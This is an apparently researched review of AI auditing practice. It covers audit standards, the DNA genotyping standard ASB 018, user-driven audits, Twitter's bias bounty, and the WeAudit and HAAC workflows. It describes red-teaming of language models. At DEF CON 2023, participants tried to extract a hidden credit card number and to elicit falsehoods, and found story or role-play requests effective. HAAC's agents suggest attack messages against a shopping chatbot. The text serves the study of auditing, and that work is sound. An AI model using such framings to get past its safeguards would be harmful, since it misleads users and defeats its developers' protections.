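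Auditors could be much more systematic with the lists they already have. Magaard found that few of the hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms in three world regions have had a published audit. Missing lists do more to explain blind spots in the private sector than in the public sector. New York's inventory, for example, does not cover the landlords, lenders and employers whose software also affects the city's residents.

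### There are no agreed standards

Of the 390 audit tools that Ojewale and colleagues collected, 184 help people set or manage standards, including 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments. But few of these 184 tell an auditor what to measure, and only 8 percent come with code or data. The head of internal audit at a social media company went further, telling Costanza-Chock and colleagues, "There are literally no standards." One auditor from a civil society group worried that policymakers were writing audits into law without settling the metrics or benchmarks, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others complained that the checklists were too vague, or that they concentrated on fairness and gave little help with anything else.

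Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that writing more standards would make this worse. Inconsistent documents pile up, nobody has the job of withdrawing obsolete ones, and a standard written for one version of a system may not suit the next. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and generate images. Companies can also game fixed tests. If a rule caps a measure of bias, a company has a financial reason to stop improving once it is just below the cap. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data.

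The proposed alternative is a permanent, independent board that would keep revising its guidance as systems changed. It would rely mainly on broad principles, such as openness about training, with some minimum rules. It would have working groups for fields such as medicine and policing, and developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI would take part. Auditors following its guidance would examine how a company builds and monitors its systems as well as the finished product. They would also report a dangerous fault even if the company fixed it before release, because a company that needed an auditor to find the fault may have missed others.

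Manheim and colleagues' proposal for an AI audit standards board rests on comparisons with other industries and has no data of its own. One comparison is with the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when new accounting questions come up. That board writes rules for company accounts, not for auditing them. AI auditing lacks both kinds of rule, so a single board would have a bigger job. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would not by itself prevent industry from capturing the process. California's legislature dropped a similar commission from SB 813 before passing it.

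Some of the variety also has a good reason. Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system cannot satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so someone has to decide which one suits the use. Auditors should not use the same metric for a benefits chatbot and an image generator. A common standard could still require them to choose a metric before seeing the results, explain their choice, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

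### Tools mostly help with testing

Ojewale and colleagues count 116 tools that help auditors analyse a system's performance, but only 43 that help them discover harms, 13 that help people campaign for changes, and two that help auditors communicate results. Only two of the performance analysis tools are specifically for qualitative work, such as making sense of interviews. Auditors have plenty of software for computing fairness metrics, but they mostly have to invent their own methods for finding out which harms matter to tenants or patients.

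The available tools also leave much of the work to the auditor. A journalist described building a custom program to collect data for almost every investigation and struggling to keep it running because such programs break all the time. A government auditor estimated that 90 percent of the work was interpreting the data and choosing useful metrics. The search found no audit tools for managing or cleaning data. This gap is probably a bigger reason audits are inconsistent than the shortage of campaigning tools, because teams that collect and clean data differently can get different answers from the same platform.

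However, the counts are weak evidence of what auditors need. They cover what people have built and advertised, mostly in English, and one good tool can be more useful than fifty poor ones. Some of the later work may not need special tools, since newspapers already know how to publicise a finding and lawyers can sue over one. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that many obstacles to having an effect had nothing to do with tools, and mentioned lack of funding in particular. The shortage of tools may itself partly reflect a lack of funding, because companies pay for software that helps their engineers test products, but few people will pay for software that helps the public object to those products.

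### Findings seldom force a change

If nobody has to act on an audit, companies have little reason to commission one. The auditors in the 2022 survey ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said company lawyers preferred not to look for discrimination, because a company that knows about a problem may have to fix it and may find it harder to deny responsibility in court. Audits then happen mainly where a company expects a good result or an outsider takes an interest, so they don't reliably cover the systems that do the most harm.

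*Gender Shades* is the best-known exception. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ classified gender in photographs of African and European members of parliament. They published each company's results in 2018, and accuracy was lowest for darker-skinned women. *Can AI be Auditable?* cites the study as an audit that helped correct a flaw as well as expose it.

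In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. Within seven months of the original audit, all three companies had released new versions of their software, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

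This pattern is consistent with publicity causing the improvement, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody had run the test on earlier versions of Amazon's and Kairos's software, which may have been improving too. The three original companies also knew what the test measured and could have focused on it, so their software may have improved less on ordinary photographs. Still, coincidence is an unlikely explanation for such large gains within a few months at all three companies that had been criticized.

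Other auditors would struggle to repeat this success, because the companies were famous, the results fit in a headline, and someone measured again later. A firm that sells tenant-screening software to landlords has less to fear from bad press, because few tenants know its name and none of them choose it. In the survey, 89 percent of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. That view is a little too cynical, since Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women. But if publicity is the main penalty, an audit's consequences depend on whether journalists find it interesting.

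The lack of consequences seems the most basic of the four causes. If companies had to act on what auditors found, there would be more money for tools, more pressure to agree on standards, and a stronger reason for regulators to find out which systems exist. But this is an inference that neither study tested, and the compulsory audits in New York and the EU show that much of the disorder can remain even when the law requires audits.

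### A standard for software that interprets DNA

US crime laboratories already have a formal standard for auditing probabilistic genotyping software, which compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA, often when several people's DNA is mixed. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. The analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

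Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases. In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* compared the standard with five audit reports on STRmix, all it could find in the only central public repository it identified. It listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, read each requirement as permissively as possible, and concluded that all five audits could count as compliant. It then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve and found that the audits fell short at every stage.

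| Aim of the standard | What it requires | What the reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst | "Include evaluating user input parameters" | Two audits used the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Judge performance against limits set in advance | "Address" accuracy and similar measures | Maryland's audit found false negative rates of up to 16% and called the performance expected, but had stated no limit |
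| Test enough samples | "Sufficient" studies | To see whether repeated runs agreed, Maryland used one sample and a New York audit used eight |
| Restrict use to samples the software handles well | No explicit requirement | No audit used the software's failures to rule out any type of sample |

The first row matters because analysts often get the number of people in a mixture wrong. In one New York audit, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. A laboratory that supplies the correct number gives the software an easier task than it will have in a real case.

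The word "sufficient" also leaves unclear how large a failure rate a test could miss. Maryland's main accuracy tests included 17 five-person mixtures. If each were a single pass-or-fail test and the software passed them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With New York's 40 mixtures, the limit would be about 7 percent. These figures are only a guide, because the real tests made several comparisons per mixture. A standard could let the laboratory choose the number of samples but require it to report how large a failure rate its test could have missed.

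These gaps can affect trials. Federal courts have excluded STRmix-type evidence when a sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. They can do this only if the laboratory has established a range. In another case, a federal court counted a program's compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence. A judge who does not check what compliance involved may trust results that the audit did not adequately support.

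The five reports show that a laboratory could adopt the standard without changing much, but the study does not show that the standard made audits worse. Three of the reports were written before the standard existed, and only Maryland claims that its report complies with it. A strict assessor might also have failed some of them. The researchers expected about a hundred such reports to exist, so these five may not be typical.

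### The danger of setting standards too early

A weak standard can be worse than none if it gives existing practice official approval. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* asks whether ASB 018 was meant to do this, since the older audits meet its requirements so easily. Once courts accept a certificate of compliance, laboratories have less reason to pay for more demanding tests, and anyone who wants to tighten the rules has to explain why the earlier cases were sound.

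In 2022, auditors were already divided over whether the law should define what an audit involves. Of the people surveyed, 47 percent wanted a legal definition, and 53 percent preferred standards and guidelines without a specific definition. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing firm Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract disingenuous firms selling worthless audits. O'Neil feared that lawmakers would fix a definition that was too narrow. Both have since proved partly right. New York chose a narrow measure that can miss a tool's bias in particular jobs, while ASB 018 is worded so loosely that almost any test satisfies it.

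A standards board could still produce either fault. Such a board wrote ASB 018 under national rules that call for openness, balance and consensus. Vague wording may have made consensus easier, since laboratories with different practices could all accept it. The board can revise the standard, and the study covers only the first edition, but a revision will help only if someone checks what audits look like under the current edition.

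The recommendations suggest a way to be strict without fixing a particular method. A standard can specify who must do each part of the work, set minimum requirements, and require the steps that make the rest checkable. A DNA laboratory would have to list the types of sample it expects to handle, state in advance what error rate it would accept, and then say which samples it will not analyse. It could still choose its own tests and replace them as the software changed. The recommendations also call for people outside the laboratories to help write the rules, especially defence lawyers, whose clients have the most to lose from a false match.

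## Why audits have been left to experts

In most AI audits, researchers, engineers, accountants or journalists decide what to test and judge the results, while the people who live with the system supply complaints or data at most. For example, a defence lawyer can speak for defendants when a standards board writes its rules, but the defendants themselves take no part in the audit. Experts have good reasons to keep some, but not all, of this work to themselves.

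### The case for experts

Measuring a difference between groups takes statistical skill, and a crowd of untrained testers can go wrong in ways that one careful tester would not. Suppose a photo-cropping tool is neutral, so that when a picture contains a Black person and a white person, it keeps each half the time. If 1,000 people try five pictures each, about 31 of them will see it keep the white person every time (1,000 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31). Those 31 are the most likely to post their results, and anyone who reads only their posts will think the tool is badly biased.

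Another reason is that companies show logs, code and model internals only to people they trust, and they can enforce a confidentiality agreement much more easily against an audit firm than against a thousand volunteers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites scholars who go further and think regulators must leave risk management to the companies that build and use AI, because public bodies cannot match the companies' expertise and resources. The essay argues against this view on the grounds that companies lack independence and are poorly placed to decide which risks to society matter.

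A finding also has to hold up if the company disputes it. A trained auditor records the exact inputs, settings and version of the system so that someone else can repeat the test. An ordinary user often has only a screenshot, and the system may give a different answer a minute later.

Some tests can hurt the person who runs them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US content moderators who said that viewing violent and abusive posts had damaged their mental health. Moderators view such posts for months, so someone who tests a chatbot for an afternoon runs a smaller risk. But a volunteer may have no training or counselling, and may belong to the group that the system insults. In many countries it is a crime to generate sexual images of children, even as a test, so nobody can responsibly ask the public to check whether a system will produce them.

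These are reasons to give experts particular jobs. A statistician should check an error rate before anyone relies on it, but may be no better than anyone else at judging which errors matter. Outsiders need a company's trust to inspect a model's internals, but not to notice what a product does to them. Users can also see years of history in their own accounts, which most experts cannot. Expert audits can be hard to reproduce too, as the reruns of the TikTok studies showed. The danger to testers justifies closing some topics to volunteers and offering support on others.

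### What users notice

The case against leaving audits to experts is that they look for harms they already know. An expert audit can test only the hypotheses that experts think of (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022, *End-User Audits*). *Everyday algorithm auditing* describes a product team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After the release, the team learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

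The paper collects 15 cases in which users exposed a problem, and examines four in depth. The best known is the 2020 complaint that Twitter's photo cropping favoured white faces. One user posted a very long picture with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the algorithm might be responding to his red tie, so the user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. This was a decent controlled comparison, though with only one pair of faces.

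Twitter had said that it tested its image-cropping tool for bias before using it. In 2021 it reported that a new test on many pairs of faces had found a 4 percent difference in favour of white people and an 8 percent difference in favour of women. The users had been right about the direction of the bias, but their examples made it look much larger. An earlier complaint, about a preview that cut off two women's heads and kept two men's, had attracted little attention. That crop was real but unrepresentative, since Twitter's test found that the algorithm favoured women on average.

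Two other cases show that the publicity a complaint gets is a bad measure of whether it is right. Booking.com users found that giving a hotel the lowest possible marks produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. A researcher confirmed this, and Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1, but the case got little publicity. Business owners on Yelp suspected that the site hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. The Federal Trade Commission received nearly 700 complaints about Yelp, and the dispute reached the courts, but nobody proved the claim. The paper's research team started with prominent cases they already knew and then searched the news for more, so the collection cannot show how often users' suspicions are correct.

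An audit needs statistics to show some harms but not others. Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", and that one label was enough to justify a fix. But after the researcher Latanya Sweeney saw an advertisement linking her name to an arrest record, she had to search for many names before she could tell whether Black-sounding ones attracted more of these ads.

### Studies with recruited users

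For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues recruited 23 people to look for harmful behaviour in everyday systems. Each spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers chose some of the searches because they expected biased results. Participants usually spotted the expected bias and often found others. In pictures of weddings, for example, many noticed that disabled people were missing.

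For the next two weeks, participants kept a diary of possible harms. They sent in 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. Only 77 described a problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. The study was about how people search, so it didn't measure how many of the 77 a systematic test would confirm.

One report said that a search for "person with disability" returned mainly canes and wheelchairs. Image generators have the same fault. For *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that the generators kept producing the same reductive picture of each disability. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises the stereotypes, which often show disabled people as sad or lonely wheelchair users and sometimes make their equipment more visible than they are.

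Other researchers then measured what the focus groups had described. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports that nearly 100 percent of one generator's images of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. The World Health Organization estimates that about 80 million people need one, or 6 percent of the world's 1.3 billion disabled people. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) provides a benchmark for disability stereotypes. A benchmark can test only the prompts it contains, which limits the seemingly sensible division of labour in which affected people explain what is wrong and specialists count how often it happens. *Toward Community-Led Evaluations* (2025) therefore had 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs write their own prompts.

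Users can do some of the counting themselves with the help of software. Lam, Gordon and colleagues built IndieLabel, a tool in which a person rates a small number of online comments. It compares these ratings with those of many earlier raters, predicts how the person would rate thousands more comments, and shows the topics where the predictions differ most from the system's decisions. Seventeen people without technical training used it to audit a popular model for detecting toxic comments. They reproduced problems that formal audits had found and raised some that had received less attention. The model missed veiled forms of hate, and it flagged slurs that the groups they once targeted now use for themselves. The tool's main weakness is that its predictions are likely to be least accurate for people whose views are unlike those of the earlier raters, and these may be the people an audit most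 needs to hear from.

### What the search auditors overlooked

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) shows how users can fail as auditors. In three workshops of two and a half hours each, 21 people compared two ways of ranking Wikipedia articles. One method matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to judge meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword method scored 0.09 out of 1 on a standard measure of relevance, while the neural network scored 1.

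Participants also preferred the neural network, but they pointed out that the famous doctors it returned were mostly male and European, which the relevance score did not capture. They also named wider dangers of search engines, such as misinformation, political polarisation and the concentration of power in a few companies. Rezk and colleagues present these concerns as impacts that expert audits tend to miss. The evidence for this is thin. Before the main tasks, the organisers had shown everyone a search for "chemist" that lacked gender and ethnic diversity, so participants already knew what to look for. The wider dangers were worries about search in general, and nobody had observed the test system causing them. No experts did the same tasks for comparison.

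In the last task, the researchers planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of Helen Keaney's biography, which the neural network normally ranked 17th for the painkiller "Tylenol". This lifted the biography into the top five, the only results participants saw. Participants initially accepted the list as genuine and became suspicious of the biography only after the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely.

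Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust that participants had built up in the neural network during earlier tasks. That is plausible, but they did not show the planted result to people who had never used the system, so inattention or politeness could also explain it. Whatever the reason, an audit that relied on these participants would probably have missed the manipulation, while a simple program that checked for repeated keywords might have caught it.

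### Bias bounties and public events

In the summer of 2021 Twitter tried to combine users' observations with technical skill by offering prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of harm in its cropping algorithm. It borrowed the idea from "bug bounties", in which companies pay hackers to report security flaws. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them step by step. The algorithm tended to favour a face more as it became slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. Other entries showed that it could crop out people with white hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic.

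These findings were new and went well beyond the original complaint. But *Everyday algorithm auditing* points out that bias bounties depend heavily on people with technical expertise, and that the contest's entrants built on what ordinary users had already noticed without any prize. Twitter had also removed automatic cropping from most image previews before the bounty, so it risked little by holding one. In November 2022, after Twitter changed hands, the new management dismissed most of the team responsible for the bounty.

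DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a much larger event in August 2023. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, including hackers and community college students. The event used eight language models from different developers, and each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make them misbehave. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 set challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to state something false as fact. The organisers reported that some of the most successful tactics, such as asking for a story or a role play, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

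This suggests that people could get harmful answers without meaning to, and the exercise gave researchers a large set of examples to study. Researchers could not tell from these how often that happens, because every participant was trying to make the models fail. The 21 set challenges also limited what participants could discover. Someone who knew from experience that chatbots give bad advice about disability benefits would have earned points for showing it only if it fitted one of the challenges.

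### Chatbots that adapt to the user

A chatbot that remembers its users may treat each one differently, which makes it hard for outsiders to test. In the August position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that many audits rely on three assumptions that don't hold for such systems.

Leaving audits to experts rests on three assumptions. The first is that auditors can specify harms without observing real use. However, they typically send prompts to a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, so they cannot see what develops over weeks. The second is that members of a group experience harm in the same way. If two people of the same ethnicity get the same recommendation for a traditional dish, one might find it thoughtful while the other feels stereotyped. The third is that harm stays the same over time, but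 someone who enjoys such recommendations at first may resent them after the tenth.

Even if a system's memory were good enough to learn what each person dislikes, Cha argues that teaching it would burden some users much more than others. People whose tastes match the system's defaults would have little to correct. Everyone else would have to sit through more bad answers, explain what was wrong with them, and perhaps reveal their religion, health or income to do so. Cha proposes letting users flag a harmful moment during a conversation, and adopt or reject descriptions of harm that other people have written.

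The paper reports no new data and covers only harms that users can recognise and feel bad about, which leaves out many of the worst ones. A person who gets a confident, friendly and wrong answer about abortion law may be satisfied with it. Some existing audits also avoid the first assumption, since the simulated TikTok accounts built up a history for ten days before anyone analysed their feeds. And if harm differs for each person and changes every month, it is hard to write a criterion that a company could fail. Cha accepts that this raises difficult questions about accountability. Auditors could still hold a company to fixed limits on wrong answers and insults, and use the flags to find harms that those limits miss.

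### The costs of taking part

The people who volunteer for audits can be a skewed group. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their recruitment form and still ended up with half as many men as women. No applicant described themselves as very conservative. The search workshops recruited on a university campus, and 17 of the 21 participants were under 35. A skewed group can still find real harms, but it will overlook some, and its reports are not a sound basis for estimating how common a harm is.

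**Unpaid work.** The Twitter users who tested the cropping algorithm in 2020 were not paid. Participants in the search workshops got £40 each. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 for each diary report, up to six, but participants sent in more than seven on average, so some of that work was also unpaid. People seem willing to work for free, so companies can easily take advantage of them. The burden is also likely to fall most heavily on the people a system treats worst, because they have the most to report.

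Audits have been left to experts partly because users' reports can be vague. In one of the workshops that followed the diary study, participants tried to write up a complaint that YouTube kept recommending game design videos by and for men. They realised that they did not know the user's age, gender or search history, or whether the browser had been in private mode. Some participants in the study also searched for a bias they expected and concluded, on little or no evidence, that it was there. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) adds that a large group of users may not share a consistent goal. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), industry practitioners described difficulty recruiting suitable users and turning their reports into something engineers could act on.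 Better forms and guidance can help, and tools such as *WeAudit* (2025) try to provide them.

Even a good report of a problem achieves nothing if nobody reads it. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) observes that reporting a problem to the people in charge of an algorithm "often feels pointless". One participant in DeVos and colleagues' study said the same about reports to Facebook and Instagram. Another wanted to go to a news agency, because developers might ignore a fault that made them money. A company can also advertise that it listens to users while ignoring most of what they say. This would be harder if companies had to publish how many reports they received, how many they investigated and what they changed.

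Vague reports are probably the easiest of these problems to fix, and unanswered ones the hardest, since better methods cannot make a company respond.

### Three things that participation can mean

People who call for participation in audits may want the public to find harms, set the criteria, or decide what happens next. A project can offer one of these without the others.

| Project | Who looked for harms | Who set the criteria | Who could order a remedy |
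|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's bounty | Anyone who entered | Entrants argued that something was harmful, and judges scored it by Twitter's rules | Twitter |
| DEF CON event | 2,244 participants | The organisers, through set challenges | The developers |
| Mack's focus groups | 25 disabled people | The participants, who did not always agree | The developers |
| IndieLabel study | 17 users | Each user, through their own ratings | The model's owner |
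| Rezk and colleagues' workshops | 21 recruits | The participants, after an introduction to auditing | The researchers, who had built the test system |

The evidence for public participation is strongest for finding harms. People can notice that a caption is wrong without representing a whole community, and adding testers with different life experiences will generally uncover more harms. An expert can check each report before anyone acts on it, so a mistaken one takes some time to check but does little lasting damage.

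*Setting criteria* is harder, because people with the same experience can want different things. One participant in DeVos and colleagues' interviews thought that if all firefighters were white men, an image search should show only white men. Others wanted the results to be more varied than reality. A well-intentioned criterion can also be a bad one. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that participants wanted the people in the images to "look" disabled, which sometimes reinforced stereotypes. If a generator showed wheelchairs in 6 percent of its images of disabled people, it would match the share of disabled people worldwide who use them, but many of the other images would show people who don't look disabled, because conditions such as bipolar disorder aren't visible in a photograph. An auditor couldn't tell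 from the statistics whether that would be an improvement.

Disabled people have a better claim than engineers to make this choice, and Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) look for ways to give communities more influence over the data that AI systems use to represent them. But a criterion applies to everyone in the group, including those who had no part in choosing it. So it matters who took part, how they were selected and whether the record shows their disagreements. These things don't matter much when someone is only reporting a fault.

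*Deciding remedies* requires power over the system, and none of the projects in the table gave participants any. Users sometimes improvise their own remedies. When TikTok users concluded that the site was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, some watched and commented on those videos to make them more visible. A public body could do better by giving affected people a formal say. In the invented city, the auditors can calculate how often the benefits chatbot is wrong in Spanish, and the council can switch the Spanish service off. But the residents know whether they would rather wait three weeks for a bilingual caseworker or get an immediate answer that is wrong one time in seven.

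## Audit workflows for people without expertise

Ordinary users notice harms that experts miss, but many do not know where to start looking, and their reports are often too vague to act on. Researchers have tried to solve these problems by breaking an audit into small steps and offering help at each one. Much of the help comes from other users in a workflow called WeAudit, and from AI agents in a later one called HAAC. Teachers in Hawaiʻi who sketched their own tools wanted something different from either.

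### WeAudit

WeAudit, published in 2025 by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, divides an audit into six activities. The team tried it on an image generator.

| Activity | Difficulty for an untrained auditor | What WeAudit offers |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Not knowing what to test | Worked examples from expert audits, and an overview of what other users have reported |
| Inspect | One set of images is hard to judge on its own | Images from two prompts side by side, and a history of earlier prompts |
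| Reflect | Sensing that something is wrong without being able to say why | An explanation of the harm in each example, and a suggestion to think of people the user cares about |
| Report | Leaving out what a developer needs to know | Set questions about what the user saw, whom it could harm and what a repaired output would look like |
| Discuss | Working alone, with only one point of view | A forum where others can comment on the report |
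| Verify | Not knowing whether anyone else would see the harm | Ratings of the report by other people |

Users can repeat these steps as often as they like, since a forum comment may suggest a new prompt to try. An earlier prototype gave users a list of harm categories to browse, but this distracted them from the task. The final version therefore shows three examples at a time from a set of 50. After a user files a report about race, it is more likely to show examples about other subjects.

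Verification was the hardest step to design. Practitioners told the team that they had no correct answers to check reports against, because much of what users found was new to them. They also warned that an unusual report might be a mistake or the only report from a member of a small group, and that a majority vote would throw out both. WeAudit therefore asks raters whether they can understand why the reporter finds the output harmful, which they can do without sharing the reporter's experience.

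Here is how one report might come about. A student sees a worked example, taken from the real tool, that compares "A politician giving a speech" with "A politician's secretary giving a speech". The explanation points out that the generator drew the secretary as a woman with an unprofessional hairstyle. (The rest of the case is invented.) The student thinks of her grandmother, a retired programmer, and types "a grandmother using a laptop". In three of the four images, a younger relative is pointing at the screen. This could pass for a pleasant family scene until she puts "a grandfather using a laptop" beside it, and only one of his four images includes a helper. She writes:

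> **What I observed:** Someone is helping the grandmother in three of four images, but the grandfather in only one.
>
> **Why it could be harmful, and to whom:** It suggests that older women can't use computers. People may believe this about women like my grandmother, who wrote software for thirty years.
>
> **What a fix would look like:** Both would get help about equally often.
>
> **Tags:** stereotyping social groups; age; gender

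In the forum, another user reports a similar result for "an old woman fixing a printer". The raters find the report clear and understand the concern. An engineer who reads it knows what to test, but not whether the generator has this bias. With so few images, a gap this large could appear more than a quarter of the time even if the generator treated both prompts alike. To find out, someone would have to generate a few hundred images for each prompt and compare the counts.

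The team tested WeAudit with 45 students in two classes at a US university. After a ten-minute introduction, the students spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator, and could then keep using the forum for three weeks. The team recruited 84 online workers to verify the reports, and showed the results to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI in their jobs. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) says that the users uncovered subtle failures that would otherwise have been overlooked, and that the practitioners found the reports actionable and were interested in using them. Four of that paper's authors also built WeAudit, so its assessment is not independent.

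The study did not compare WeAudit with a simpler version, so it cannot show which features helped, or whether the students would have found as much with a plain prompt box and 40 minutes. The team chose students to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an unproven system, but this leaves open how well WeAudit works for those communities, whose experience matters most for these audits. In interviews, practitioners gave their opinions of the reports, which are weaker evidence than a generator fixed in response to them.

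### HAAC

HAAC, short for Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, appeared in September 2026. Park and colleagues, three of whom work at eBay, designed it to audit chatbots that recommend products. It keeps WeAudit's first four activities but uses AI agents in three of them, and it adds two activities for the practitioners who receive the reports.

| Activity | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
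| Explore | Suggests messages that might provoke a failure | The auditor sends, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | Nothing | The auditor reads the chatbot's answer and decides whether to go on |
| Reflect | Flags possible failures and rates the risk | The auditor confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Report | Drafts the report | The auditor edits and submits it |
| Synthesise | Groups the reports from many audits | Nothing |
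| Review | Nothing | Practitioners decide which findings matter |

The division between agent and person follows from what each does well. A false medical claim may be one sentence in an otherwise sensible recommendation, and an agent that reads the whole conversation can catch it when a tired person would miss it. Whether the claim is harmful depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer, and models still judge this unreliably. But HAAC lacks WeAudit's last two activities, so no other auditor discusses or checks a report before it reaches the practitioners.

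Park and colleagues tested HAAC with 71 students from a single course, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system fail. Each student looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, spending 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents first. Failures included unsafe recommendations, invented product details and discrimination.

| | Without agents | With agents |
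|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attempts | 11 | 51 |
| Mean success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Kinds of product per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with the agents, six had a lower one, and 35 found nothing in either session. Most of those 35 may have made too few attempts. The students made only about four in each session, and even if they had all had the same chance of success, about 28 would have found nothing.

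Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had otherwise, and six said the suggestions pulled their own attempts in the same direction. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 percent of the time when the agents were available and 4.4 percent of the time without them. The students may have learned from the agents' examples, but those who chose to write their own messages when they had agents may also have been the better attackers.

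### How much the students relied on the agents

The agent that looks for failures flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. Students recorded the same type of failure as the agent on 96 percent of those, and the same severity on 81 percent. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One student said that when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

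Agreement alone doesn't prove that the students deferred to the agent, since both could have been right. But the students judged only 51 attempts successful, so there were at least 224 flagged attempts that they did not consider successes. Yet they rated 133 attempts as high or critical in severity. The simplest explanation is that many students rejected the agent's claim that the chatbot had failed but left its category and severity in the record. If so, many of the reports ranked as most severe would describe attempts in which the student didn't think the chatbot had failed.

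This reliance also makes the main result harder to interpret. The students judged their own attempts, and in one of the two sessions they could see the agent's opinion as they did so. Some of the increase from 4.0 to 14.2 percent could therefore have come from students being more willing to call something a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They liken careless comparisons to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents.

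The experiment also switched all three agents on or off together, so it can't show what each contributed. The study of *Vipera* (2025), an audit tool for image generators, is better designed for this because it includes one version of the tool without AI support and another that also lacks the visual map of what the images contain. HAAC's agents and the shopping chatbot also all ran on the same Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model does not recognise a certain kind of bad advice, the chatbot may give it and the agents may fail to flag it.

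### What practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues then gave the students' reports to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. The practitioners used a dashboard that groups attempts by strategy, type of failure and product, and includes unsuccessful attempts. They understood the overall pattern quickly but wanted more information before acting on it.

- **Coverage.** They wanted to see how often the students had tested each category and how often the chatbot had failed. One asked who had taken part and what the broad label "safety" included.
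- **A way to repeat the attack.** After a repair, they wanted to run the same sequence of messages under the same conditions. One practitioner wanted to use this during beta testing to see whether each new version was better or worse.
- **The cause.** One asked whether the failures came from the model or from a missing filter around it, because the repair would be different.
- **Evidence about the agents.** They wanted to know when someone had last updated the suggested attacks and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", one said.

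They also disagreed about what to fix first. One started with the most frequent failures and another with the most severe, while a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare. Four people from one industry are too few to show how common these views are, but their requests are reasonable for any audit. For instance, if someone replaces the agent that flags failures between two audits, the number of flags may fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

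Park and colleagues recommend keeping the whole attack, the reason for the verdict, the version of each system involved, and a record of what the agent wrote and what the auditor changed. Practitioners could use that record to see quickly when the auditor had accepted a report without editing it.

### Tools designed by teachers in Hawaiʻi

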